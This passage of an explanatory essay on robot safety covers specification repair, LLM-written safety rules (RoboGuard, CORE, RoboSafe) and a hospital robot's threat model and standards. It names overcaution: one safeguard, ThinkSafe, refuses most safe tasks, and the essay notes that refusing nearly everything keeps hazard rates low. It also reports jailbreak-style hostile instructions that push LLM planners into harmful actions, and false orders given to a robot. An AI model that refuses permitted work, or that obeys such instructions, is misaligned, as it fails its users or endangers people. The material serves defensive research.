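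The 2026 paper gives two repairs that keep every guarantee. One assumes □◇ active, so the line may be locked but always becomes active again. The other assumes □(granted → active), meaning the line is active whenever the arbiter has granted access. Under the second repair, the arbiter can win by making the assumption false, as the parked robot did with the cart. The paper does not discuss this flaw. In ordinary GR(1) synthesis the environment moves first, so it can lock the line at every step, and the arbiter can then win only by granting access to the locked line. The first repair avoids this problem, but a monitor cannot refute □◇ active, although it could refute the original assumption.

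The paper's program searches for several repairs and ranks them instead of accepting the first. In five case studies, it found repairs that preserved all the original guarantees. Keeping every guarantee is sensible, but it favours repairs that assume more about the environment, so someone still has to check whether the new assumptions are true.

### What repair cannot fix

Repairing a specification by adding observed transitions generalises very little. In the factory, the obstacle can make 12 moves between the four regions, and the robot can be in any of four regions during each move. That gives 48 combinations, without counting the skills, and the robot has learned one of them. A program could relax the assumption more broadly, for example by allowing the obstacle to move between the Walkway and the Aisle at any time. But then the obstacle could block either route whenever the robot approached,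 and no controller could guarantee delivery. The learning program in the mine test generalises better because it looks for a condition such as "no methane" instead of recording a single event.

Harm can also occur during the seconds that repair takes. Meng and Kress-Gazit acknowledge that no new skill can help if the obstacle enters the Aisle when the robot is already there. A robot in Assembly can safely wait 16 seconds for a search, but a car at 30 metres per second would travel 480 metres in that time. Georgescu and colleagues pause the agent during repair, which is easy in a video game, but pausing a robot in a mine does not stop water from rising. The fallback controller has to keep the robot safe until the repair is finished, so repair suits machines that can stop safely. Faster machines need responses that designers have computed in advance.

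Repair also cannot respond to a hazard that no proposition represents, such as the patch of oil in the Aisle. In *Guaranteeing high-level behaviors while exploring partially known maps*, Sarid, Xu and Kress-Gazit describe a partial remedy for maps, in which a robot adds new regions to its specification as its sensors detect them, then computes a new controller without losing track of what it has already done. But the designer defines in advance what a region is and which rules apply to it, so the software could add a closed lane to the map as a new region without representing that it is closed.

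Some warning that an assumption has failed may come from the robot's performance instead. *Robot Proficiency Self Assessment Using Assumption Alignment Tracking*, by Cao, Gautam and colleagues, describes a robot that tracks how well the assumptions of its decision-making algorithms fit its surroundings and hardware, and uses this to estimate how well it will do its task. If the estimate falls, an operator could look for the cause, even if the robot has no proposition that represents that cause.

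### How an opponent could exploit repair

An opponent can use repair to steer the robot. They can push the obstacle into the Aisle to send the robot through the Walkway, where they may be waiting. If the repair program is allowed to weaken guarantees, they can try to create a situation in which it drops a rule they want removed. They may not need to touch the obstacle if they can falsify the sensor data. Relaxations also accumulate in Meng and Kress-Gazit's procedure because no step restores an assumption once the program has weakened it, so a relaxation caused by a single prank or sensor error remains in the specification.

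Weakening a true assumption cannot make it false, because the weaker version only allows more behaviour. Learning new assumptions from observation is riskier. Wong and colleagues start with a set of candidate assumptions and update each one when an observation contradicts it. An opponent could exploit such learning by leaving a fire door open for a month, until the robot's software relied on it being open, and then shutting it on the night of a burglary.

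Designers can limit the damage by marking some guarantees as unchangeable, letting relaxations expire unless the event that triggered them recurs, and requiring evidence from independent sensors. They can also refuse to rely on any learned assumption that someone could benefit from breaking. None of these measures is hard to implement, but each makes repair slower or less flexible for honest users. There is little evidence on how well they would work, and Georgescu and colleagues leave adversarial settings to future work.

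### Who should approve a changed rule

The right person depends on what the repair changes.

| Change | Consequence | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken an assumption | The controller has to handle more situations. | Nobody in advance, but the software should log it for review. |
| Add a skill | The robot may go somewhere new or handle something differently. | The operator, unless the skill is within limits set beforehand. |
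| Add or strengthen an assumption | The proof depends on something new. | Someone who can check the assumption on site or make it true. |
| Weaken a guarantee | The robot may do something that was forbidden. | The person responsible for the safety of those affected. |

Users who want a delivery should not be able to approve a weaker safety guarantee, because they gain from the change while somebody else may bear the risk. But they may be the best people to confirm that a door opens every morning. Whoever approves a change needs to see it in terms they can check, such as the distance of 1.32 metres, rather than the unexplained livelock prompt.

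Human approval can also fail. One of Waymo's remote agents gave a wrong answer to a clear question about a school bus, and during the San Francisco power cut the agents could not answer quickly enough. For urgent changes, the people responsible should therefore approve a range of repairs before the robot starts work. A factory might let the robot take any new route as long as it stays in the marked lanes, moves below walking speed and still meets every safety guarantee. If the Walkway is a marked lane, the robot could then adopt move_2 without asking. For anything outside the range, it would have to stop in a safe place and wait for a person.

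## Deriving safety rules on site from general instructions

In some recent systems, the designer supplies only a few general rules, such as "do not harm anyone", instead of the specification that a repair program starts from. A language model then writes specific rules for the place where the robot is operating. Other software enforces these contextual rules, often with the same automata and barrier functions used for handwritten specifications.

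### Writing a formula for each map

Many robots now take instructions in ordinary language. A language model, called the planner, turns a request into a list of actions, for example "go to the lobby, then inspect the door". A hostile user can word a request so that the planner produces harmful actions. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026, puts a second language model between the planner and the motors. This model never receives the user's words, so the user cannot influence it directly.

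Before deployment, the designer gives the shielded model a description of the robot's possible actions and a short list of rules. The main tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not harm others, and stay away from hazardous areas. During operation, the model also receives a map that the robot's perception software keeps up to date. The map is a scene graph, a network of regions the robot can enter and objects it has detected. Its links show which regions the robot can drive between and which regions it can reach each object from.

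The atomic propositions come from this map. Each one pairs an action with a place or an object, so a robot with the single action "goto" and a map of two regions has two propositions, goto(region_1) and goto(region_2). When the robot discovers another region, it gains another proposition. The designer therefore doesn't have to list the regions beforehand, which removes one reason a fixed formula can miss a hazard.

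Suppose the map contains a lobby, a fire exit and a construction area. The model goes through the general rules one at a time, writes out its reasoning, and might produce these formulas:

□¬goto(construction_area)

□(goto(fire_exit) → ◇¬goto(fire_exit))

The first keeps the robot out of the construction area. The second follows a pattern, given in the model's instructions, for rules against blocking a place. It lets the robot pass through the fire exit but not end its plan there. It sets no deadline for leaving, so a robot that blocked the exit for an hour before moving on would comply.

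RoboGuard joins all the formulas with "and" into one specification, which a program translates into an automaton that tracks whether a plan has kept the rules so far. The program runs the planner's list of actions through the automaton. The plan "lobby, construction area, lobby" puts the automaton in a rejecting state at the second action, and no later action can move it out of that state. If a plan ends in an accepting state, the robot carries it out. Otherwise RoboGuard discards the plan and substitutes the safety specification, so the robot may do only what the rules allow.

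In this simple case of minimum-violation planning, the algorithm as printed accepts or rejects a plan as a whole, so if one step is forbidden, it rejects the harmless steps too.

### How often unsafe plans got through

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on seven kinds of harmful request, including blocking an emergency exit and driving into a person. They worded each request in ten ways and tried each version on three sets of simulated maps, which gave 210 trials for each form of attack. The table shows how often the robot accepted an unsafe plan.

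| Instructions | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests made openly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| The most effective hostile instructions, prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Hostile instructions from an attacker who sees RoboGuard's decisions | not tested | 2.5% |
| Hostile instructions from an attacker who also sees its map and rules | not tested | 5.2% |

The robot completed all the safe tasks with and without RoboGuard. Most of these were simple, such as finding somewhere to sit or counting chairs, so they don't show how often RoboGuard would block a harmless but unusual request.

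In trials with a real wheeled robot, the planner accepted all 35 hostile requests without RoboGuard and none with it. However, a system that fails 8% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of passing all 35 trials. One trial shows why the rules have to change during a task. The user told the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person, the shielded model wrote a rule that kept it away from them.

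Designers can replace the general rules without changing anything else. For a disaster-response robot, Ravichandran and colleagues dropped the privacy rule, because the robot has to look for victims, and added one against obstructing first responders. For a construction robot, they dropped the rule about hazardous areas. Only one unsafe plan got through across both tests.

Much of the protection comes from making the model reason step by step before it writes a formula. On maps of an office building, removing this step raised the share of unsafe plans from 4.3% to 12.8%. When the researchers also made the model's output more random, the share rose to 25.7%, although this made no difference when the model reasoned first. The experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Current models are much stronger and would probably make fewer mistakes, but attackers can use them too.

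### Finding rules in camera images

RoboGuard needs a map of labeled objects, and it checks whole actions, such as going to a region. CORE, which Ravichandran and colleagues published in February 2026, works from camera images and corrects the robot's motion directly. The robot starts without a map, and the designer supplies only broad guidance, such as "follow pedestrian social norms."

A vision-language model first names the things in the image that matter for safety. It then describes safe and unsafe regions with four operators.

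| Operator | Region | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ON | a surface, such as one meant for travel | ON(floor) |
| NEAR | a solid object that the robot could hit | NEAR(desk) |
| AROUND | the surroundings of a hazard or a person | AROUND(wet_floor_sign) |
| BETWEEN | the space between objects of one kind | BETWEEN(cone) |

The model should mark BETWEEN(cone) as unsafe when it sees the line of traffic cones that a collision filter would let the robot drive through. If two rows of cones mark a driving lane, it should mark BETWEEN(cone) as safe. The model's instructions explain that hazard markers in a line, a curve or a perimeter can close off an area, and that some gaps are intended as gateways. They don't mention cones, and they leave the model to judge the arrangement.

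Next, a segmentation program, which works out which pixels belong to which object, finds the cones in the image. For BETWEEN, CORE fills in the smallest convex shape that contains them all. The safe part of the image is everything in a safe region that is not also in an unsafe one. A depth camera then places the pixels on a floor grid of 20-centimetre squares. For each square, the program counts how many readings were safe and how many were unsafe:

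P(safe) = n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe)

A square counts as safe if at least half of its readings label it safe. This rule filters out occasional errors, but it gives a missed hazard and a false alarm the same weight. If the model recognises a hazard in only four readings out of ten, the square still counts as safe. A designer who considers a missed hazard worse can raise the threshold, but this produces more false alarms.

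The barrier function h(x) is the robot's distance from the edge of the safe area, negative if the robot is outside it. CORE treats the gaps between the cones as unsafe, so h is negative there, and the ordinary barrier condition stops the robot at the line of cones.

### What CORE gained in the trials

Ravichandran and colleagues ran 60 simulated trials in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In half of them, the planner's route led somewhere the robot should not go, such as past a line of cones or close to a working forklift. In the other half, the route was safe and the filter was not supposed to intervene.

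| Method | Success in all trials | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rules supplied by the researchers | 98.3% | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| CORE | 95.0% | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Rules fixed beforehand | 55.0% | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Collision avoidance only | 50.0% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The most informative comparison is with a method that also used a language model, with the same explanation of the operators and the same filter, but required the model to write its rules before the robot had seen the site. The model produced generic rules, such as avoiding anything that indicates a hazard, and these worked only where the hazard had a prominent sign.

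The 30 unsafe trials used only six scenes, with five starting positions in each, so they are better evidence that CORE works from different starting positions than that it works for many kinds of hazard.

CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 laboratory trials (86.6%) on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. CORE completed 13 of 15 safe tasks and prevented 13 of 15 unsafe ones.

### Rules about timing

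CORE's rules concern places, and RoboGuard's rule about the fire exit has no time limit. In a kitchen, the danger often comes from what the robot fails to do next. *RoboSafe* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to write rules as short Python snippets, which are run before each action.

Some of these rules concern the present scene. For example, the robot may not switch on the microwave while there is a fork inside. Others concern the sequence of actions, such as turning the stove off within two steps of turning it on. In LTL, this would be

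□(turn_on(stove) → (○ turn_off(stove) ∨ ○○ turn_off(stove)))

RoboSafe blocks any action that would break a rule about the scene. If the robot is about to break a rule about the sequence of actions, RoboSafe inserts the missing action and then returns to the original plan.

In a simulated home, robots without protection carried out 84.11% of hazardous instructions, and RoboSafe reduced this to 4.78%. The share of safe tasks they completed fell from about 96% to 89%. ThinkSafe, an earlier safeguard, reduced hazardous actions almost as far, to 7.56%, but its robots completed only 24% of safe tasks. A robot can therefore easily keep its rate of hazardous actions low by refusing nearly everything.

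RoboSafe performed much worse on long tasks with hidden timing hazards. With it, robots produced a safe plan in 37% of these tasks, compared with 10% without protection. RoboSafe also stores the rules it generates for later use. It keeps only rules whose code ran without an error, but such code can still express the wrong rule.

### Rule libraries, spoken rules and constitutions

A designer can give a model a library of rules to choose from instead of having it invent every rule, but choosing well also appears to be difficult. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, wrote 93 rules for robots that handle objects on a table and trained a small model to pick the ones that apply. In 150 unfamiliar combinations of task and scene, the model found only 37.48% of the applicable rules, and it picked exactly the right set four times.

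Wu and colleagues therefore added an inspector, a vision-language model that checks each plan before the robot carries it out. If the plan is unsafe, the inspector corrects the rules and the planner tries again. After three failures, the robot asks a person for help. Three versions of the inspector classified 90.0% to 97.7% of 390 plans correctly and recovered about 98% of the missing rules. The study doesn't distinguish unsafe plans that the inspector approved from safe plans that it rejected, although approving an unsafe plan is much more dangerous.

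In a test of the whole system, which began with no experience of the scenes, people judged the final plan safe and complete in three of the first ten scenes and five of the last ten. The library also grows as the inspector proposes new rules and another model, GPT-5.5, approves them. GPT-5.5 also describes the scenes and writes the plans, so it may approve a rule set that doesn't cover a hazard its own description left out.

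People at the site can supply rules too. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, built a filter that accepts instructions such as "Don't go under the standing desk" while the robot is working. A language model turns each instruction into a form that lists the type of rule, the object, the distance to keep and the maximum speeds. In 60 attempts, it filled in the form correctly 52 times and asked for clarification the other eight times. A person can also mention things that no camera would reveal, such as that a patient is asleep, but this approach depends on someone noticing the hazard and reporting it.

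Google DeepMind's robot constitutions are written in ordinary language and meant to apply everywhere. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes how to generate such rules automatically from real-world data. It also introduces the ASIMOV benchmark to test them, with 500,000 situations based partly on hospital injury reports. A model receives a situation and an instruction, with or without a constitution, and judges whether the instruction is desirable. The best agreement with human judgement was 84.3%.

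Later versions of the benchmark move beyond judging instructions and come closer to supervising a robot at work, which is harder. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues) tests whether models recognise physical danger and step in. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the July 2026 version, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model that directs a robot refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person when it is uncertain.

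Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, which together prevent most accidents, and doesn't present this kind of stopping as a guaranteed safety system. The comparison works best when the layers fail for different reasons, because two models that receive the same camera image may both miss the same wet-floor sign.

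### What the proofs cover

RoboGuard and CORE both come with proofs, but the proofs concern obedience to the generated rule and not whether the rule is right. Let φ be the rule that the model generates and ψ the rule that the designer would have wanted in that place. The robot can break ψ only if it breaks φ or if φ permits something that ψ forbids. Therefore

P(robot breaks ψ) ≤ P(robot breaks φ) + P(φ permits something that ψ forbids)

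RoboGuard's theorem makes the first term on the right zero for any plan the planner may propose. The theorem does not cover the second term, and Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the unsafe plans that passed the guard to unsuitable formulas from the shielded model. Similarly, the barrier condition in CORE keeps the robot inside whatever area the program has marked as safe.

The filter in Brunke, Zhang and colleagues' *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* controls a robot arm that carries things such as a cup of water or a lit candle. For each object on the table, a language model decides whether the arm may move its load above, below or around that object. The filter then builds a barrier function for each forbidden region, such as the space above a laptop.

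In 40 test runs with a human operator, the arm never entered a forbidden region or broke a collision rule. When a filter checked only for collisions, the arm violated the rules up to 65% of the time, depending on the load and the scene. These figures count violations of the rules that the model generated. In a separate test against more than 50 correct rules, the model found 99% of them, but only 60% of the rules it generated were correct. An arm that never breaks the generated rules may therefore be obeying many unnecessary ones, and could still break a necessary one that the model missed.

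The proof doesn't cover every generated rule. For example, the filter discourages the arm from tilting a cup of water by adding a penalty to its calculation, because a strict limit might leave the arm with no permitted movement. Feng, Zhang and Bansal make no formal claim that their filter keeps a robot safe indefinitely. The filter tries a random sample of possible movements over a short period, so it may overlook a safe one.

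### Why the remaining failures happen

In CORE's trials, all the failures began while the software was working out a rule or where it applied. The robot never broke a rule that the software had correctly placed in the scene.

Some failures began when a model missed a rule. In one hospital trial, the wet-floor sign was clearly visible, but the model's output listed only the floor, a bin and a table, and stated that there were no hazards. RoboGuard's model had trouble with complex rules about timing and with objects with more than one use, such as a hammer, which can be a tool or a weapon.

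Other failures came from wrong grounding. One simulated robot failed to finish a safe task because noisy depth readings showed an obstacle that wasn't there. On the real Spot, grounding errors and missed objects caused three of the four failures, and an overly strict rule caused the other. Grounding can also subtly change a correct rule. CORE widens the outline of a hazard by a fixed number of pixels, which cover more ground when the hazard is farther away. From the camera's specifications, I calculate that the margin on either side of a sign is roughly 14 centimetres when the sign is 3 metres away and 32 centimetres when it is 7 metres away.

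Delay contributed to both of CORE's failures to prevent unsafe behaviour in simulation. The model produced the correct rule from a later image, but not in time. It took 4.1 seconds per image on average, during which a robot moving at 0.35 metres per second travels 1.4 metres. Another model that Ravichandran and colleagues tried took 26.6 seconds, enough for the robot to travel more than 9 metres.

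Finally, the map may be wrong. RoboGuard's simulated tests supplied the map as text and assumed it was correct, so the 2.3% failure rate doesn't include perception errors. If the robot doesn't detect a person, the map gives the shielded model no basis for a rule about that person. Shielding the model from the user's words also doesn't protect it from someone who changes the surroundings. For example, anyone can keep such a robot out of a corridor by putting up a wet-floor sign, or let it into a dangerous one by removing the sign.

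### The conditions behind CORE's 90% bound

Ravichandran and colleagues also calculated that CORE would complete at least 90% of journeys without entering an unsafe area. They assumed that the robot heads straight for a hazard at 0.35 metres per second and can detect it from 4 metres away. If the model takes about 3 seconds per image, it has three chances to recognise the hazard before the robot arrives. They assumed a 75% chance of success each time, a cautious estimate based on the 85% that the model achieved on test images. If the three chances are independent, the probability that the model misses the hazard every time is 0.25³, or 1.6%, well below the permitted 10%.

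The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that errors in different images are independent, because a model that misses a sign in one image may well miss it in the next. The method can allow for this by reserving part of the permitted risk for places where detection does not work. The main text reserves a third, but the calculation in the appendix reserves nothing and assumes that the 75% detection rate holds everywhere. Without that assumption, the calculation certifies only 75% of journeys, because the model might detect every hazard in three quarters of places and none in the rest.

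The measured delay for rule writing and grounding was also about 5 seconds rather than 3, which leaves time for only two attempts. The robot would have to slow down to about 0.26 metres per second to have time for the third.

The choice of model also depends on whether attempts are independent. A smaller version of CORE's model took 2.2 seconds per image but recognised 67% of unsafe regions, compared with 85% for the larger one. Over 4 metres, the smaller model has time for five attempts and the larger one for two, ignoring grounding time. If the attempts are independent, the smaller model misses a hazard on every attempt 0.4% of the time and the larger one 2.3%. If a model that misses a hazard once always misses it, the figures are 33% and 15%, and the larger model is better. Designers therefore need to test a model on many consecutive images of the same hazard, as well as on separate images.

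### Whether the specification problem has only moved

These systems arguably move the specification problem instead of solving it. RoboGuard's guarantee depends on the assumption that a language model writes the right rules for the building. That is harder to check than the factory robot's assumption about the obstacle, because a monitor has no correct list of rules to compare the generated ones with, and if it had one, the robot could use that list directly.

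General instructions also leave some questions open, as Hart thought laws do. Whether a robot that films a corridor respects privacy depends on who uses the corridor and who can watch the recording. If the designer has not settled this, the answer depends on the model's output, which may differ in the next building. Designers still determine which rules the model can express. RoboGuard's "goto" action does not include a speed, so no formula built from it can require the robot to pass people slowly.

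I think this objection is correct but incomplete, because fixed specifications also fail. In CORE's simulated trials, rules fixed beforehand failed to prevent 25 of 30 unsafe tasks, while CORE failed to prevent two. A hazard that a fixed specification omits also leaves no trace in the robot's records. In the hospital, CORE's model at least wrote that there were no hazards, and an engineer could compare that statement with the image. Researchers can measure how often such mistakes occur and try to reduce them, but the measured rate applies only to places similar to those they tested.

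The generated rules can also supplement handwritten ones. If the robot must obey both, it keeps the protection of the handwritten rules even when a needed rule isn't generated. Where stopping is safe, an unnecessary rule only delays the robot.

The filter can still block many safe journeys when hazards are rare. Suppose that one journey in 1,000 meets a contextual hazard and that the rates from the Spot trials hold. Per 1,000 journeys, the filter would prevent 0.87 unsafe entries and stop the robot from completing about 133 safe journeys, or roughly 150 for each unsafe entry prevented. That would be too many if the only danger were a damp floor, but it could be worthwhile if the robot might otherwise drive into an open lift shaft. Both rates come from only 15 trials, so an operator would need to measure them again on site before relying on this comparison.

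## What designers must supply in place of a complete list of rules

Even systems that write their own rules start from human decisions. Before RoboGuard could run, Ravichandran and colleagues wrote its general rules, described the robot and listed its possible actions. Designers who use repair programs or ranked rules must make similar decisions, such as which guarantees the system may weaken.

The table lists eight of these decisions, with a possible answer to each for a hypothetical robot that carries medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards.

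| What people must decide | A possible answer for the hospital robot |
|---|---|
| The operational design domain, and what happens at its edge | The robot works in corridors, lifts and wards on four floors. A fire alarm is outside the domain, so the robot clears the way and waits. |
| A threat model: who may act against the robot, and through which channels | Thieves and pranksters may talk to it, block it, put up signs or use a stolen badge. They cannot alter its software or the fire alarm system. |
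| General rules, in order of priority | Never hit anyone. Do not obstruct an evacuation. Keep medicines from unauthorised people. Keep a metre away from people. Deliver on time. |
| The sensors, vocabulary and actions available to any rule | The robot has cameras, a badge reader and a wire from the fire alarm panel. Its rules can mention "alarm", "goto" and "unlock". |
| An input channel that opponents cannot reach | The robot accepts signed messages from the pharmacy's computer and the signal from the fire panel. |
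| A fallback for each kind of place | It waits in an alcove, for example, but never in a doorway. |
| Measured error rates | Staff test how often it misses an alarm, fails to clear a corridor or refuses a genuine badge. |
| Who may change a rule | The hospital's safety officer and the manufacturer must both approve a change to a safety rule. |

Rostamnia and colleagues sort the changes that robots may have to adapt to into six categories: knowledge, perception, actuation, system, mission and environment. A designer can look for gaps in such a list by checking it against these categories. Worn brakes, for example, are a change in actuation, and they lengthen the stopping distance that every fallback relies on. None of the six categories is specifically for opponents, so the list needs a separate entry for the threat model.

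### A fire drill

Ravichandran and colleagues mention that a robot needs to behave differently in the same hallway during an emergency. A robot carrying painkillers along a corridor towards a lift could face this when a fire drill starts. The alarm releases the magnets that hold the fire doors open, the lifts go to the ground floor and stay there, and staff begin pushing beds through the corridor.

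Whether the robot reacts to the alarm depends on its sensors and vocabulary. If no proposition represents the alarm, the robot breaks no rule by driving on and waiting in the lobby for a lift that will not come. A rule-writing model like CORE's would not help much, because it works from camera images and would have to infer the alarm from people's movements.

If the robot receives the signal, it leaves its operational design domain at once, wherever it is. The outcome then depends on the fallback for that place.

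| Where the robot is | What it does when the alarm starts |
|---|---|
| Wide corridor (2.4 metres) | It goes to the nearest alcove. If people block the way, it stops against the wall. |
| Narrow corridor (1.5 metres) | It leaves by the nearest clear end and then looks for an alcove. |
| Fire doorway | It clears the doorway before doing anything else, so that the door can close. |
| Lift | It gets out when the doors open and waits beside the lobby wall. |
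| Pharmacy | It stays there. |

With only the general instruction to stop when unsure, the robot would do well in the pharmacy and badly in the doorway. In the corridors, the result would depend on the width. The robot is 0.6 metres wide and can park 0.1 metres from a wall. That leaves 1.7 metres in the wide corridor, enough for a bed one metre across, but only 0.8 metres in the narrow one.

The fallback also needs a deadline. In signal temporal logic, □(alarm → ◇[0,30] alcove) requires the robot to reach an alcove within 30 seconds of any moment when the alarm is on. If the alcoves are 20 metres apart, the robot is never more than 10 metres from one, and at half a metre per second it arrives within 20 seconds. This assumes nobody is in the way, which is doubtful during an evacuation, so the robot still needs the option of stopping against the wall.

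Suppose the only route to the alcove passes half a metre from a patient. If the rule about keeping a metre away ranked above the rule about evacuations, the robot would stay in the path of the beds. The inventory ranks the evacuation rule higher, so the robot can pass slowly without touching anyone.

Finally, the robot should treat the alarm as over only when the fire panel reports a reset. If the software treats silence as the all-clear, the robot will go back into the corridor when staff mute the siren to talk.

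### A person who gives false orders

While the robot waits in the alcove, a man in a hospital tunic tells it that the drill is over, that the pharmacy has recalled the painkillers, and that it must unlock its drawer.

His first remark is a claim about the environment. If speech can change the truth value of "alarm", he can send the robot out among the beds without making it break a rule. The protected channel must therefore carry facts as well as orders. In this hospital, only the fire panel can end the alarm, so the remark has no effect.

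The order to unlock the drawer tests the vocabulary first. If "unlock" is missing from the designer's list of actions, a guard like RoboGuard cannot forbid it, even though the general rules protect the medicines. With the action listed, the hospital can require

□(unlock → authorised)

and let only a valid badge or a signed message from the pharmacy make "authorised" true. The software doesn't have to judge whether the man is lying. Without a protected channel, it would have to, and he could keep trying different stories.

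The threat model in the table includes a thief who has stolen a nurse's badge, so the designer has a reason to let each badge open only the drawer for its owner's ward. With eight drawers, the thief gets at most an eighth of the load. Without a written threat model, the hospital might have considered stolen badges only after a theft.

Wrongly refusing a genuine badge matters as well as wrongly accepting a false one. Suppose nurses open drawers 200 times a day and the reader refuses one genuine badge in 100. Twice a day on average, a nurse then cannot get at the medicines they need. A stricter reader could make theft easier, because staff may respond to refusals by sharing badges or leaving drawers open.

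The hospital must also decide what each person may order.

| Person | Permitted orders | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone nearby | Stop, or move aside | Button or speech |
| Ward nurse | Open that ward's drawer | Badge |
| Remote supervisor | Stop, start, or go to a safe place | Protected connection |
| Pharmacist | Change the destination | Signed message |
| Safety officer and manufacturer together | Change a safety rule | Signed software update |

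Anyone can stop the robot because a needless stop usually wastes a few minutes, while a needless start may injure somebody. Someone could abuse this by pressing the stop button while the robot is in a fire doorway. Staff therefore need a way to release the brakes and push the robot clear by hand.

### From the inventory to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a US standard that Koopman helped write for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products, requires one. The standard lets manufacturers choose their technology but requires them to defend the choice.

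For the hospital robot, one claim in the safety case might be that it rarely obstructs an evacuation. Suppose tests show that it misses one alarm in 1,000 and fails to clear its corridor in one alarm out of 20. Suppose also that it is in a narrow corridor during one alarm out of 10. If a missed alarm always causes an obstruction, and the other two events are independent, the probability of an obstruction is at most

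0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.006

or 0.6%. An alarm sensor ten times as reliable would reduce this only to 0.51%. Routes that avoid narrow corridors would reduce it to 0.1%, so the hospital should change the routes first.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because crowds are most likely to trap the robot where the corridor is narrow. If the robot gets stuck only in narrow corridors, the figure rises to 5.1%. A reviewer can find this weakness because the argument is written out, and can question the figure because it was calculated from measured error rates.

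### What standards for vehicles and industrial robots cover

The most detailed standards on these questions concern road vehicles, so a hospital robot's designer can borrow from them but need not follow them. ISO 34503 (International Organization for Standardization, 2023) distinguishes the operational design domain from the "target operational domain", the real conditions in which the vehicle will have to work. The fallback has to cover every condition that is in the target domain but not in the design domain, such as the hospital's fire alarm.

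ISO accepts that no practical description of D will cover everything that occurs in T. It therefore calls for an objective boundary and for fallback manoeuvres when a vehicle crosses it. "While the fire panel reports an alarm" is objective, whereas "during an emergency" is not. The standard also recommends tests outside the design domain, but its scope excludes requirements for monitoring the conditions. A designer could therefore describe the boundary perfectly and still build a robot that cannot detect when it has left the domain.

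ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, including those caused by an insufficient specification or by sensors or algorithms that perform too poorly (ISO, 2022). The standard has separate clauses for known and unknown scenarios. The first fire drill would be an unknown hazardous scenario for a team that had not thought of alarms. After the drill, the scenario would be known, and the team could write and test a rule for it. For scenarios that remain unknown, engineers have to estimate the remaining risk and keep watching for incidents once the vehicle is in use.

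False orders mostly fall outside ISO 21448, which includes foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks on security vulnerabilities. Neither standard may cover a prankster who diverts a robot with a genuine wet-floor sign, since this exploits no security flaw. A single threat model avoids this gap because it starts from what people can do to the robot.

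ISO 10218 applies to industrial robots and the workplaces where companies install them. Its 2025 revision added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety. But the standard is not meant for service robots in places open to the public, so it would not settle how a robot should behave in a hospital corridor.

### European machinery law from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery comes closer to the hospital case because it has rules for "autonomous mobile machinery", which performs its safety functions without constant attention from an operator. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive.

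| Decision | What the regulation requires |
|---|---|
| Operational design domain | The instructions must describe the intended travel areas, working areas and danger zones. |
| Threat model | Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazard, where the risks make this appropriate. |
| Sensors | The machine must work in an enclosed zone, detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk assessment. |
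| Protected channel | Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data from tampering, and the machine must record interventions in its software. |
| Fallback | Losing power or a network connection must not create a hazard. |
| Error rates | The manufacturer must estimate how likely and how severe each injury would be. |
| Authority | Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if the change could create a hazard. |

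The largest omission is context. A detector that finds every person and obstacle would satisfy the sensor requirement as written, but it would not show what a line of cones or a fire alarm means. The manufacturer's general duty to assess risks still covers the resulting hazards if they are foreseeable.

The law allows remote supervisors only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only if they can see where it is working, directly or through cameras. Because of these limits, the supervisor cannot unlock the drawer even if the man in the tunic telephones with a convincing story. Waymo's remote agents had a broader role, in which a wrong answer could send a car past a school bus.

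Another part of the same provision, that the machine must not be able to operate when remote supervision is inactive, could cause trouble in a fire. If the fire cuts the hospital's network, the robot may have to stop in a narrow corridor, yet the loss of a connection must not create a hazard. The text is unclear on whether the robot may first drive to an alcove. A cautious designer would keep it out of corridors where it could not safely stop, which again means changing its domain.

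The ban on hazardous rule changes is harder to reconcile with rules written on site. On a strict reading, it bars any language model that sometimes makes mistakes from writing safety rules during operation, because any mistake "could lead to" a hazard. A manufacturer might answer that the handwritten rules stay fixed and the generated ones only add restrictions. That works in an ordinary corridor, but during the drill, a generated rule that closed off the space around every person could leave the robot no way to reach the alcove, so the generated rules would have to rank below the evacuation rule.

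The regulation also adds requirements for "self-evolving" systems. Their control systems must not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Manufacturers must keep data on safety-related decisions for a year. According to the European Parliament's summary, an outside body must assess safety components whose self-evolving behaviour comes from machine learning. The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that never changes but writes different rules in each building, though the ban on hazardous rule changes applies either way.

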